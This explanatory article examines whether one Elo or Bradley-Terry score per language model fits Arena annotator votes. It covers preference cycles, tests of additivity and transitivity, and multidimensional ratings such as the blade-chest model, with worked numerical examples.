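# Multidimensional rating systems from games as models of what annotators prefer

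## What one rating per model assumes

A rating system turns the results of contests between pairs of players into numbers that predict later contests. The best known is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It gives each player one number. Since 2023, public leaderboards have rated language models in much the same way. Two models answer the same request, a person called an annotator votes for the better answer, and the vote counts as the result of a game.

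A rating system that gives each player one number cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Such cycles occur in games, so researchers of Go, chess and esports have built multidimensional ratings, which give each player several numbers. The same mathematics applies to votes between language models, but whether it helps depends on annotators' preferences.

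### How Arena collects and scores votes

Much of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over grades because a large crowd of strangers will not share one grading scale. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. In January 2026, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users.

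The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the rankings have included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles. Arena found that these votes were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same organization as the model used earlier in the chat, and it added a term for each bias to its scoring. The leaderboard has also corrected for answer length and formatting by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

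The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked models by Elo, with a chatbot called Vicuna-13B on top at 1169 points. (LMSYS was the group that ran the site.) Elo converts the gap d between two ratings into an expected score, which is the higher-rated player's share of wins with a tie counting as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64, so the higher-rated model should take about 64% of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies the same formula to 1.8 million Arena battles and also counts "both are bad" as a tie.

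The table also expresses each win probability as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the win probability divided by the loss probability. A value of 0 means an even match, and a negative value means a loss is more likely than a win.

| Rating gap | Expected score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 57% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 200 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 400 | 91% | 2.30 |

Gaps near the top of a leaderboard usually fall at the small end of this range. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the software behind the leaderboard, analyzes a public set of votes in which the first model is rated 63 points above the tenth. With that gap, the first should win only about 59% of the votes between them.

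After each game, Elo adds K × (result − expected score) to a player's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant such as 16 or 32. Suppose A has 1100 points, B has 1000 and K is 32. A's expected score is then 0.64. If A wins, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points, and B loses as many. If B wins, B gains about 20 points and A loses as many, because that result was more surprising. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that this rule is gradient descent on the log loss (the average penalty for the probability a model gave to what happened), so each result moves the ratings a little in the direction that would have made it more probable.

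Recent games therefore weigh more than old ones. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but not a fixed language model. LMSYS found that its ratings were unstable, and for a while it averaged them over 1,000 random reorderings of the same votes. It replaced the method in December 2023 because, according to its *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023), it had the whole history of votes in one place and most of its models did not change. The new method gave almost the same ratings and ranks, but more sensible error bars. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that an online score adapts when the votes change in character, and for the same reason never converges.

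The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It has one equation:

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score

Elo uses the same equation on a different scale (100 Elo points equal 0.58 in log-odds), so an Elo rating is a running estimate of a Bradley-Terry score. Fitting the model directly means finding the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable, and the order of the votes does not affect the result. Chiang and colleagues also divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site showed that pair, so that frequent pairings do not dominate. Only differences between scores matter, so a leaderboard has to fix one model's score, or the average, at an arbitrary value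 such as 1000.

None of this checks whether the equation is true. Chiang and colleagues point out that the estimates behave well statistically even where the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, provided the error bars are calculated with the right formula. The estimates are then of the best approximation that one score per model allows. Balduzzi and colleagues show what this approximation means when every pair counts equally. The ratings stop moving exactly when each player's predicted total wins equal its actual total, and many different sets of results share the same totals. A leaderboard can therefore have narrow error bars and get every model's average right but still be wrong about a particular matchup.

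### Additive, transitive and cyclic results

The matchup matrix is a square table of the log-odds for every pair of players, with one row and one column per player. The entry for B against A is minus the entry for A against B, so n players have n(n−1)/2 separate entries, which the Bradley-Terry model has to reproduce from n−1 free scores. The largest public log of Arena votes covers 129 models, which gives 8,256 pairs and 128 free scores.

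One rating per model is attractive because it requires few votes. Arena may list a model once it has about 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If those votes are spread over a hundred opponents, each pair gets ten, far too few to estimate each matchup separately. One score per model pools the votes from all the matchups, and the scores also give a prediction for two models that have never been compared directly.

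Giving each model one rating assumes that results are additive: the log-odds of A beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. This means the odds multiply. If A beats B two times for every loss, and B beats C three times for every loss, A must beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a set of ratings can reproduce all the win probabilities exactly if and only if this holds for every three players.

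People often describe the assumption as transitivity, which is weaker. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of Arena mainly over private testing and uneven sampling, lists it that way, saying that if A beats B and B beats C, the scores imply that A beats C. The scores also fix how often A beats C. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out the several grades of transitivity that statisticians distinguish for results that involve chance. The grades differ in how often A must beat C when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

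- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two win rates.

A moderate version uses the smaller of the two rates. Additive results always satisfy the strong condition, but non-additive results can satisfy it too, as these invented results show. The last column is the log-odds of A over C minus the value it would have if the results were additive.

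| Results | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Log-odds of the three matchups | Departure from additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62% | 73% | 82% | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0 |
| Strongly transitive, not additive | 62% | 73% | 92% | 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 | +1.0 |
| Weakly transitive only | 62% | 73% | 55% | 0.5, 1.0, 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Cyclic | 62% | 73% | 38% | 0.5, 1.0, −0.5 | −2.0 |

Only the last row contains a cycle. In the two middle rows, the order A, B, C agrees with every matchup, so a leaderboard that published only ranks could be correct. But a reader who used a single rating per model to calculate how often A beats C would still get a wrong answer.

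Arena's votes contain departures like those in the middle rows. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that were not ties, but their results against the same other models implied that it would win 60.3%. The better model still wins, so this is not a cycle, but its margin is larger than a single score per model allows.

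Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example of a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo, with a network that evaluates positions, beat a second version, with a network that proposes moves, in 70% of games. The second version beat an older program called Zen in nearly all of their games, and Zen beat the first version in 60%. Predictions from Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs had the wrong favorite in two of the three matchups, including a 59% chance that the second AlphaGo version would beat the first. The researchers then split the matchup matrix into the best-fitting score differences and a cyclic component, which is what remains after subtracting those differences.

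### Where a cycle among annotators could come from

Cycles arise in games when a strategy that beats most opponents has a weakness that one particular counter-strategy exploits, even though the counter may do poorly against everything else. In rock-paper-scissors, which is purely cyclic, all three moves get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts an even match for every pairing even though paper always beats rock.

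In an Arena battle, each language model writes its answer without seeing the other's, so neither can exploit a weakness in its opponent as a game player can. Any cycles must therefore come from the judging or from the mix of things people ask for. Okahara and colleagues find similar explanations across the literature on cycles, which attributes them either to data that mix several consistent rankings or to outcomes that depend on several attributes of the two contestants.

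The simplest mixture has three voters. The first ranks the models A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

| Matchup | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C, 2 to 1 |

Each voter's preferences are consistent, yet the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. On a leaderboard with one score per model, the three models would tie for first place, and the ratings would predict a 50 to 50 split for each pair when the actual split is 67 to 33.

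The cycle in this example is fragile. In a population made up only of these three types of voter, A beats B unless the second type makes up at least half, B beats C unless the third type does, and C beats A unless the first type does. The cycle therefore exists only while every type stays below one half. The majorities also narrow if the voters are less certain. If each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with a gap of 1 in log-odds between neighbors in its order, voters of the first and third types prefer A to B 73% of the time, and those of the second type 12% of the time. With equal numbers of each type, the average is 53%. The cycle remains, but it would take about 1,300 votes on each pair before a 95% interval of typical width excluded an even match.

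Disagreement among voters breaks additivity much more easily. Suppose half the voters prefer A to B by 2 in log-odds, and B to C by the same amount, while the other half see no difference and choose at random. A then beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. With one score per model, A would have to beat C 83% of the time, but the mixture gives 74%, even though everyone who has a preference agrees on the order. Fang and colleagues treat such mixtures as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, with a separate set of scores for each hidden group of voters.

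Overall votes can cycle even when all annotators agree about every prompt, because models can rank differently on different kinds of prompts. This can happen if the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C on code, B, C, A on fiction, and C, A, B on factual questions. Arena's prompts are varied. In a December 2023 post, LMSYS sorted 50,000 of them by topic and found topics ranging from role-play to programming advice. The mix also changes with the site's rules. Arena reports that the converted chats it began to count in 2026 contain longer and harder prompts and more coding.

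Cycles can arise in a third way, from the choices of a single person. Amos Tversky's experiments of 1969, which Okahara and colleagues cite as evidence of inconsistent human judgment, used a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly and the chance of winning rose slightly at each step. Some participants took the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, whose chances looked nearly equal, but took the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in chances was plain. Their choices formed a cycle because they changed the criterion from pair to pair. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this in a first session, so the experiments show that a person can choose this way but provide little evidence of how many people do.

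The same could happen with chatbots. An annotator might prefer A's answer to B's and B's to C's because each reads a little better than the next and the differences in accuracy are too small to notice, but prefer C's to A's because the accumulated errors in A's are noticeable. Arena's votes could not show this directly. Each vote compares two answers, and as Bakshi and colleagues note, Arena has each prompt judged only once, so there is no record of one person comparing all three answers. A cycle in the vote totals could come from different people, different prompts or changing criteria, and the totals alone would not show which.

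### Prediction as the test

A rating system with several numbers per language model will nearly always fit its training votes more closely than one with a single score each, because it can fit chance results as well as real differences. To compare the two fairly, a researcher fits both to the same votes and checks which predicts held-out votes with lower log loss.

Bakshi and colleagues test rating models on unseen votes in three ways. They hold back a random fifth of all votes, which tests whether a rating model has estimated familiar matchups well. They hold back every vote on a fifth of the pairs, so those matchups must be predicted from the others. They also train on earlier votes and predict later ones, by which time the voters and their prompts may have changed. A rating model that has found a real cycle should do well on the first test. In the second, it has to place each language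 model correctly from its other results. One score per language model is hardest to beat on this test, and a rating model whose extra numbers have only fit noise will make worse predictions.

Even predicting these cycles perfectly would reduce log loss only slightly. Researchers measure log loss in natural-logarithm units, and a millinat is a thousandth of one. Giving each side a 50% chance on every vote produces a loss of 693 millinats per vote when ties are left out. In the three-voter example, where each majority is two to one, using the cycle's true probabilities would reduce that loss by 57 millinats. With the less certain voters, whose cycle has win rates of 53%, the reduction would be about 1.5. For comparison, Bakshi and colleagues report a loss of about 1,050 millinats per vote for plain Bradley-Terry scores on real Arena votes, with ties as a third possible outcome. Giving all three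 outcomes equal probability would produce a loss of 1,099.

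## Testing whether votes fit one score per model

Least squares gives every model a score from any votes that link the models together, even random ones. Before replacing one score with several, an analyst has to find out how far the votes depart from a single score per model, whether chance explains the departure, and whether it includes any cycles. Tests for this differ in their null hypothesis, which is the assumption a test tries to reject.

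| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap test of the cyclic component | One score per model explains every win rate | The results are not additive |
| Likelihood-ratio test | One score per model explains every win rate | Some other information about a pair helps to predict its votes |
| Transitivity test | Some three models break weak stochastic transitivity | The models have a consistent order |
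| Rankability test | The direction of each result is a coin flip | Some common order exists, though one score may still fit badly |

None of the four can prove that a cycle exists. Proving one requires enough votes on three particular matchups to determine which model wins each.

### Splitting the matchup matrix

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 55%. In log-odds these are 0.847, 0.405 and 0.201. A's row of the matchup matrix contains 0 (against itself), 0.847 and −0.201, which average 0.22. The averages for B and C are −0.15 and −0.07. When every pair has the same number of votes, these row averages are the scores whose differences best fit the matrix by least squares.

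The Hodge decomposition splits each entry of the matrix into the difference between the two scores and a remainder.

| Matchup | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.484 |
| B against C | 0.405 | −0.079 | 0.484 |
| C against A | 0.201 | −0.284 | 0.484 |

The remainders are the cyclic component. With three models, they are the same on every pair and equal the sum of the log-odds around the loop, 1.453, divided by three. The squared remainders add up to 0.70 and the squared log-odds to 0.92, so the cyclic component accounts for about 76% of the squared total and the scores for the other 24%. The scores rank C above B, although B beats C, because B loses so heavily to A.

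Votes on a leaderboard are spread unevenly, and many pairs have none, so the analyst replaces the row averages with weighted least squares, which weights each pair in proportion to its votes and leaves out missing pairs. The squares still add up if they carry the same weights. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the condition for additive results when pairs are missing, which is that the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. If the compared pairs contain no loop, scores fit any results perfectly, and *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows that a test based on the remainders then has no power.

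The "cyclic component" can be large even when there are no cycles, so its name is misleading. Suppose the models have a strict order and the better of any two wins exactly 60% of the time, however far apart they are in the order. The log-odds are then 0.405 for every pair, but additive results would require larger values for models further apart. If all pairs of n models meet equally often, the cyclic component accounts for (n−2)/(3n) of the sum of squared log-odds, which is 11% for three models and 31% for 32.

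Votes that don't fit one score per model can put a leaderboard in the wrong order even when they contain no cycles. In an example from Xing, A wins about 60% of its votes against each of B and C, while B beats C 88% of the time. Although A beats both, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B's large margin over C gives it more wins overall.

### Allowing for sampling noise

Even when one score per model is exactly right, the scores won't fit the observed win rates perfectly, because each win rate comes from a limited number of votes. In a close matchup, log-odds estimated from n votes have a standard error of about 2/√n, or 0.14 for 200 votes. A parametric bootstrap estimates how large a cyclic component this noise alone would produce.

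1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the votes.
2. Simulate new votes from the fitted win probabilities, with as many on each pair as in the real data.
3. Compute the cyclic share of the squared total in the simulated votes.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The p-value is the fraction of simulations in which the share is at least as large as the real one.

Xing ran this test on Arena votes, starting with 57,477 battles between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of battles) and kept the pairs that still had at least 100 votes. The largest connected group contained 32 models, 74 of their 496 possible pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic component held 4.2% of the squared total. In 2,000 simulations, noise alone produced an average of 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. The p-value for the observed 4.2% was 0.008. It was 0.046 with a minimum of 50 votes per pair and 0.008 with a minimum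 of 200.

The departure from additivity is therefore probably real, but noise alone would produce more than half of the measured share. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best single scores lose 0.0013 bits (0.9 millinats) per vote. Single scores would lose more, about 1.5 millinats, even on the weak three-voter cycle described earlier, where win rates are 53%. Xing also shows that the loss in nats is about one eighth of the average squared remainder. A loss of 0.9 millinats therefore implies a typical remainder of about 0.09 in log-odds, so in a close matchup one score per model is typically off by about two percentage points.

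Xing cautions that the votes are pooled across many prompts and annotators, and that pooling can create a cyclic component by itself. Xing also notes that the analysis covers only the pairs that Arena chose to show often, so the other 422 pairs might fit better or worse.

The choice of pairs matters more because it changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out that Arena adjusts how often it draws each model as models come and go, and that the voting public changes too. Suppose Arena collects votes on A against B and on B against C, and each matchup has log-odds of 1. It later collects votes on A against C from voters half as sensitive to quality as the earlier voters, so the log-odds are 1 instead of 2. Everyone agrees on the order, and the votes from each period fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but the combined votes have a remainder of 0.33 on every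 pair.

Xing's own explanation has the same form. Annotators have limited attention and notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds of a vote are then the real difference in quality multiplied by the attention the comparison receives. Equal attention to every pair would only rescale the scores, but when attention varies from pair to pair, the log-odds no longer sum to zero around a loop. The excess was largest on coding prompts, where careful judgment probably takes the most effort, but Xing does not claim that the Arena votes establish this mechanism.

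Singh and Davidov use the remainders in a formal test of fit. Their statistic is the sum of the squared remainders, each multiplied by the number of comparisons on that pair, and the test rejects additivity when this sum exceeds a threshold found by simulation. They developed the test for results with a margin, such as points in basketball, and discuss how to extend it to wins and losses. It rejected additivity in all nine National Basketball Association seasons they examined.

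Their simulations also show why counting cycles, as a classical test from 1940 does, is not enough. The count uses only which item won each matchup and ignores the margin. In simulations with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair, and a cyclic component built from only two triples of items, counting cyclic triples detected the misfit 8% of the time, while the test based on remainders detected it 82% of the time.

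Even the better test is weaker when comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs. In another simulation, the three pairs with the misfit had 20 comparisons each, and most other pairs had two or three. The test detected the misfit 11% of the time when it used every pair, and 68% when it used only pairs with at least ten comparisons. This supports Xing's decision to set a minimum number of votes per pair, although doing so leaves a smaller and less typical set of matchups.

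### Testing whether extra information helps

A likelihood-ratio test compares two models of the same results, one of which has extra terms. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, applied this test to eight datasets. Seven came from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone and the board game Renju. The eighth was the log of about 1.5 million Arena battles among 129 models.

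They split each dataset at random into two halves and used the first half to compute two extra numbers for every matchup. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the second half twice, with and without those numbers as predictors. If one fixed score per player fully explains the results, the extra numbers should improve the fit only by chance, and statistical theory predicts how large that improvement should be. The test rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for Arena and below 0.0001 for each of the others.

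The extra numbers differed between datasets. For six of the games, Tang and colleagues used the two players' ratings from the first half. With those ratings, the test failed to reject the Bradley-Terry model on Arena or Hearthstone, and algebra explains why. The scores in the second fit can take any values, so they can absorb any multiple of the difference between the two fixed ratings. The sum of the ratings cannot help systematically either, because Tang and colleagues first swap the order of the players at random. With plenty of data, these predictors should therefore add nothing, even when results are far from additive. The tiny p-values on the six sparser games may partly reflect the difficulty of estimating so many scores. The Go data, for example, have 426,000 players with about 60 games each.

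For Arena and Hearthstone, they switched to predictors that the scores cannot absorb. They gave each player two numbers, u and v, fitted to the first half, and used the two products in this expression:

(A's u × B's v) − (B's u × A's v)

The expression is the building block of disc decompositions and can represent a cycle. The Arena result therefore means that a rating with two numbers per model, learned from half the votes, improved the fit to the other half by more than chance would. This is evidence against one fixed score per model and agrees with Xing's result, which came from a different method.

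It does not prove that a cycle exists, because the same expression can also represent results with a clear order. For example, the order is clear in the invented case from earlier, where A beats B by 0.5 in log-odds, B beats C by 1.0 and A beats C by 2.5.

| Model | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

The expression gives (0.5 × 1) − (0 × 2) = 0.5 for A against B, 1.0 for B against C and 2.5 for A against C, so it reproduces all three results. These results are strongly transitive, but with enough votes the test would still reject the Bradley-Terry model. Other causes of a rejection are possible. Bakshi and colleagues find that the misfit in Arena votes occurs among similar models, such as related models from one lab.

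Tang and colleagues ran a second version of the test, using each player's Elo rating just before the game as predictors. They were concerned that matchmaking might depend on earlier results, which would leak information between the two random halves. That concern is reasonable for Arena, where strong models tend to meet strong models and the ratings of the two models in a battle have a correlation of 0.37. The second version rejected the Bradley-Terry model on Arena with a p-value below one in ten billion. But recent ratings also help to predict votes whenever the voters or their prompts change over time, so the rejection could be due to those changes rather than to any lasting pattern between particular models.

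With 1.5 million battles, a test can also give a very small p-value when the departure from one score per model hardly affects predictions. In the same paper, plain Elo often predicted results better than richer rating systems did.

### Testing for an order

Failing to reject additivity or transitivity is only weak evidence that the property holds, because there may be too few votes to detect a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore reverses the usual null hypothesis. Its null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails among at least three of the models, so rejecting it is evidence that transitivity holds for all of them.

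Three models can form a cycle in two directions. For each triple and each direction, the statistic measures how strongly the votes contradict that cycle. Every matchup whose majority went against the cycle contributes

2n × [x ln(2x) + (1−x) ln(2(1−x))]

where n is the number of votes on the pair and x is the observed win rate. The contribution is zero at 50% and grows as the result becomes more lopsided. The test takes the smallest total over all triples and both directions, in other words the cycle that the votes come closest to allowing. If even this total exceeds 4.23, the test rejects at the 5% level. The threshold is the same for three models as for a hundred.

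Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 55%. The hardest cycle to exclude has C beating A, and only the 55% result contradicts it. That result contributes 0.01 per vote, so concluding that the three models have an order takes about 420 votes on each pair.

The test needs far more votes when models are closely ranked. On the leaderboard described earlier, 63 points separate the first model from the tenth. If the gaps between consecutive models were equal, each model would beat the next 51% of the time, and establishing the order of three adjacent models would take more than 5,000 votes on each pair. A whole leaderboard is therefore unlikely to pass the test, even if its models are perfectly transitive.

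Toyoda tried the test only on simulated votes. The false rejection rate stayed close to 5% in the hardest case, where two matchups are exactly even. An earlier test by other researchers, which assumes that no matchup is even, went well above 5% in that case. Toyoda's test requires the same number of votes on every pair, which Arena's data does not have. Toyoda leaves the extension to unequal vote counts for future work.

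Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, test something more basic, whether the results contain any common order at all. They again use the Hodge decomposition, but measure the share of the squared total that the score differences explain. Their test keeps the size of every margin, flips its direction at random many times, and records how often the flipped results fit a set of scores at least as well as the real ones. It does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula, and it stays valid when votes on the same pair are correlated, provided the directions of the margins are independent. In one of their simulations, where the contestants were equal but votes on a pair were correlated, a Bradley-Terry test of equal scores wrongly found a difference 59% of the time, compared with 5% for their test.

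They applied the test to 22,998 Arena comparisons among 20 models, treating each pair of models in each language as one result. They ran 24 analyses, one for each of 20 languages and one for each of four model families. Thirteen detected a common order, 10 did not, and one had too few results to reach significance whatever their direction.

The test detected an order most clearly among eight models derived from Meta's LLaMA. A single score per model explained 79.8% of the squared total, compared with 26.4% expected from random directions, and none of 199,999 random flips reached that share. This does not contradict the evidence against additivity, because models can have a clear order even when the margins between them are not additive.

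Two models built on Pythia, an open model, gave a different result. One won 109 of the 164 votes between them, and a test based on the Bradley-Terry model found a clear difference. Luo and Liu's test did not, because some of the nine languages favored the other model. Its p-value was 0.27 before correction for multiple tests. Two models cannot form a cycle, so this result concerns only whether the languages agree. Luo and Liu stress that failing to detect an order leaves open whether one exists.

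Even when the test detects an order, the winner may not be secure. The English votes passed the test, but removing 139 of the 20,670 judgments was enough to move first place from GPT-4 to Claude Instant.

### Cycles reported in Arena votes

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, do list specific triples as violations of transitivity. Their subject is how to find the best model cheaply, and their method needs only one model that beats each of the others. They found such a model in all seven datasets they examined, which cover chat, search, vision, and image and video generation. In four of the seven they also found triples that break weak stochastic transitivity. Three of the four datasets are these:

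| Votes | Reported violation |
|---|---|
| Early Arena chat | RWKV-4-Raven-14B over chatglm-6b, chatglm-6b over gpt4all-13b-snoozy, but RWKV-4-Raven-14B not over gpt4all-13b-snoozy |
| Arena vision tasks | Gemini 2.0 Flash over Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Arena image generation (anonymized models) | B over D 52%, D over C 52%, C over B 51% |

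The fourth violation is among video generators. The more recent chat votes, which cover five models, contain no violation, and neither do the search votes.

Apparent cycles often arise by chance. If three models are exactly equal, the winner of each matchup is random. Two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles, so the models will appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many votes are collected. *Game Arena* (2026), which had eight language models play the social-deduction game Werewolf, shows this effect in real results. The full set of games contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each.

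A reported cycle passes a noise test only if all three of its matchups do, so the closest matchup determines how many votes are needed. In the image-generation triple, that is the 51% result, which would need about 9,600 votes for a 95% interval to exclude an even match. The pairs at 52% would need about 2,400 each. Showing that the triple is not additive would take only about 1,150 votes on each pair, because that test pools the three matchups. The difference is proportionally larger in the worked example at 70%, 60% and 55%. About 24 votes on each pair would show that its results are not additive, but confirming the cycle would take about 380 on the closest pair.

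Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison per pair for the early chat triple and ran no noise test. The data Luo and Liu used, which include some of the same models, average 121 comparisons per pair. With that many votes, a 95% interval extends about nine percentage points either way, so all three matchups would have to be at least as lopsided as 59 to 41 for their intervals to exclude an even split.

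Even that standard is too lenient for a triple found by searching. Twenty models contain 1,140 triples, each of which could form a cycle in two directions. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, a 55% win rate between two models needs about 1,650 votes to be statistically significant. The early chat triple may be a true cycle, but the published evidence does not rule out chance, which can also produce cycles among closely matched models.

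## Blade-chest models and vector Elo

When votes do not fit one score per model, an analyst can add numbers that describe how each model does against particular opponents. Research on games has produced two systems that do this. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published the blade-chest model in 2016, and Balduzzi and colleagues published vector Elo, which they call mElo, in 2018. The systems represent a contest differently, but both add the same kind of term to the difference between the two competitors' scores.

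### The duel behind the blade-chest model

Chen and Joachims pictured each match as a duel. Every player has a blade to attack with and a chest to protect. Each of these is a point in a space of d dimensions, which means a list of d numbers. The player whose blade is closer to the opponent's chest has the advantage. In the distance version of the model, the log-odds that A beats B are

|B's blade − A's chest|² − |A's blade − B's chest|² + A's score − B's score

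where the vertical bars stand for the distance between two points. A benefits when B's blade is far from A's chest and when A's own blade is close to B's chest. The scores cover the general strength that a player has against everyone. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the whole expression, as a matchup matrix requires.

A player's blade can lie far from its own chest, so A can threaten B while being exposed to C, which a single score cannot express. The fitting procedure uses only who beat whom and places the points where they best explain the results, so the coordinates do not stand for skills named in advance. With chatbots, one model's blade lying close to another's chest would mean only that annotators tend to favor the first model when comparing the two.

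The inner-product version replaces the distances with products:

A's blade · B's chest − B's blade · A's chest + A's score − B's score

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Expanding the squared distances shows that the distance version equals twice the product terms, plus a quantity that depends only on A (the squared length of its chest minus that of its blade), minus the same quantity for B. The scores can absorb these quantities, so the two versions can represent exactly the same matchup matrices. Nevertheless, Gu, Duan and Kashima report in *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison* that the inner-product version always predicts better in practice. If so, the difference must come from the fitting.

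If every player's blade coincides with its own chest, the vector terms cancel in both versions, leaving only the score difference, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and Joachims used this fact to control overfitting. They minimized the log loss plus a penalty equal to a constant λ times the squared distance between each player's blade and chest, summed over all players. When λ is zero, the penalty does not constrain the points, and as λ grows, each blade moves toward its own chest and the model approaches Bradley-Terry. At intermediate values, a blade and chest move further apart only if that reduces the log loss by more than it increases the penalty.

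### Rock-paper-scissors in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough for the distance version to represent rock-paper-scissors. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes an arrangement with the three chests at the corners of an equilateral triangle of side length L and each blade exactly on the chest it beats.

| Player | Position of its chest | Position of its blade |
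|---|---|---|
| Rock | Corner 1 | Corner 2, on scissors' chest |
| Scissors | Corner 2 | Corner 3, on paper's chest |
| Paper | Corner 3 | Corner 1, on rock's chest |

When rock meets scissors, rock's blade is at distance 0 from scissors' chest. Scissors' blade is at corner 3, a distance L from rock's chest. With equal scores, the log-odds that rock wins are L² − 0 = L². By symmetry, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock with the same log-odds, so a larger triangle makes the cycle stronger.

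| Side L | Log-odds | Win rate of each favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 0.83 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |

The top two rows match the cycles in the examples with three types of voter, where the majorities were 53% with uncertain voters and 67% with certain ones. No triangle reaches the 100% of the real game, but one with a side of 3 gives 99.99%.

The inner-product version needs even less. Gu and colleagues show that one number for the blade and one for the chest can produce a cycle. These values do it:

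| Player | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | −1 | −1 |

For rock against scissors, the formula gives (1 × 1) − (0 × 0) = 1. It also gives 1 for scissors against paper and paper against rock, so every favorite wins 73% of the time. Doubling all six numbers raises the log-odds to 4 and the win rates to 98%.

### Why enough dimensions can fit anything

A short proof shows that a blade-chest model with n dimensions can reproduce any matchup matrix for n players.

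1. Give player j a chest with 1 in coordinate j and 0 everywhere else.
2. Give player i a blade whose coordinate j is half the log-odds that i beats j.
3. The product of i's blade and j's chest picks out that one coordinate, so it equals half the log-odds that i beats j.
4. The product of j's blade and i's chest equals half the log-odds that j beats i, which is the same number with a minus sign.
5. Subtracting the second product from the first gives the full log-odds that i beats j.

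In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.847. A's blade has 0.4235 in B's coordinate and B's blade has −0.4235 in A's, so the difference is 0.847, as required.

The proof works by copying the matrix into the blades, so it gives no reason to expect good predictions. Each coordinate of a blade affects only one matchup. If two players have never met, the coordinates for that matchup can take any value, so the model has no basis for a prediction. If they have met ten times and one won seven, the model gives that player a 70% chance next time, however much of the margin was luck. A table of observed win rates would do just as well. Bakshi and colleagues found that blade-chest and similar models gain almost nothing on held-out Arena votes.

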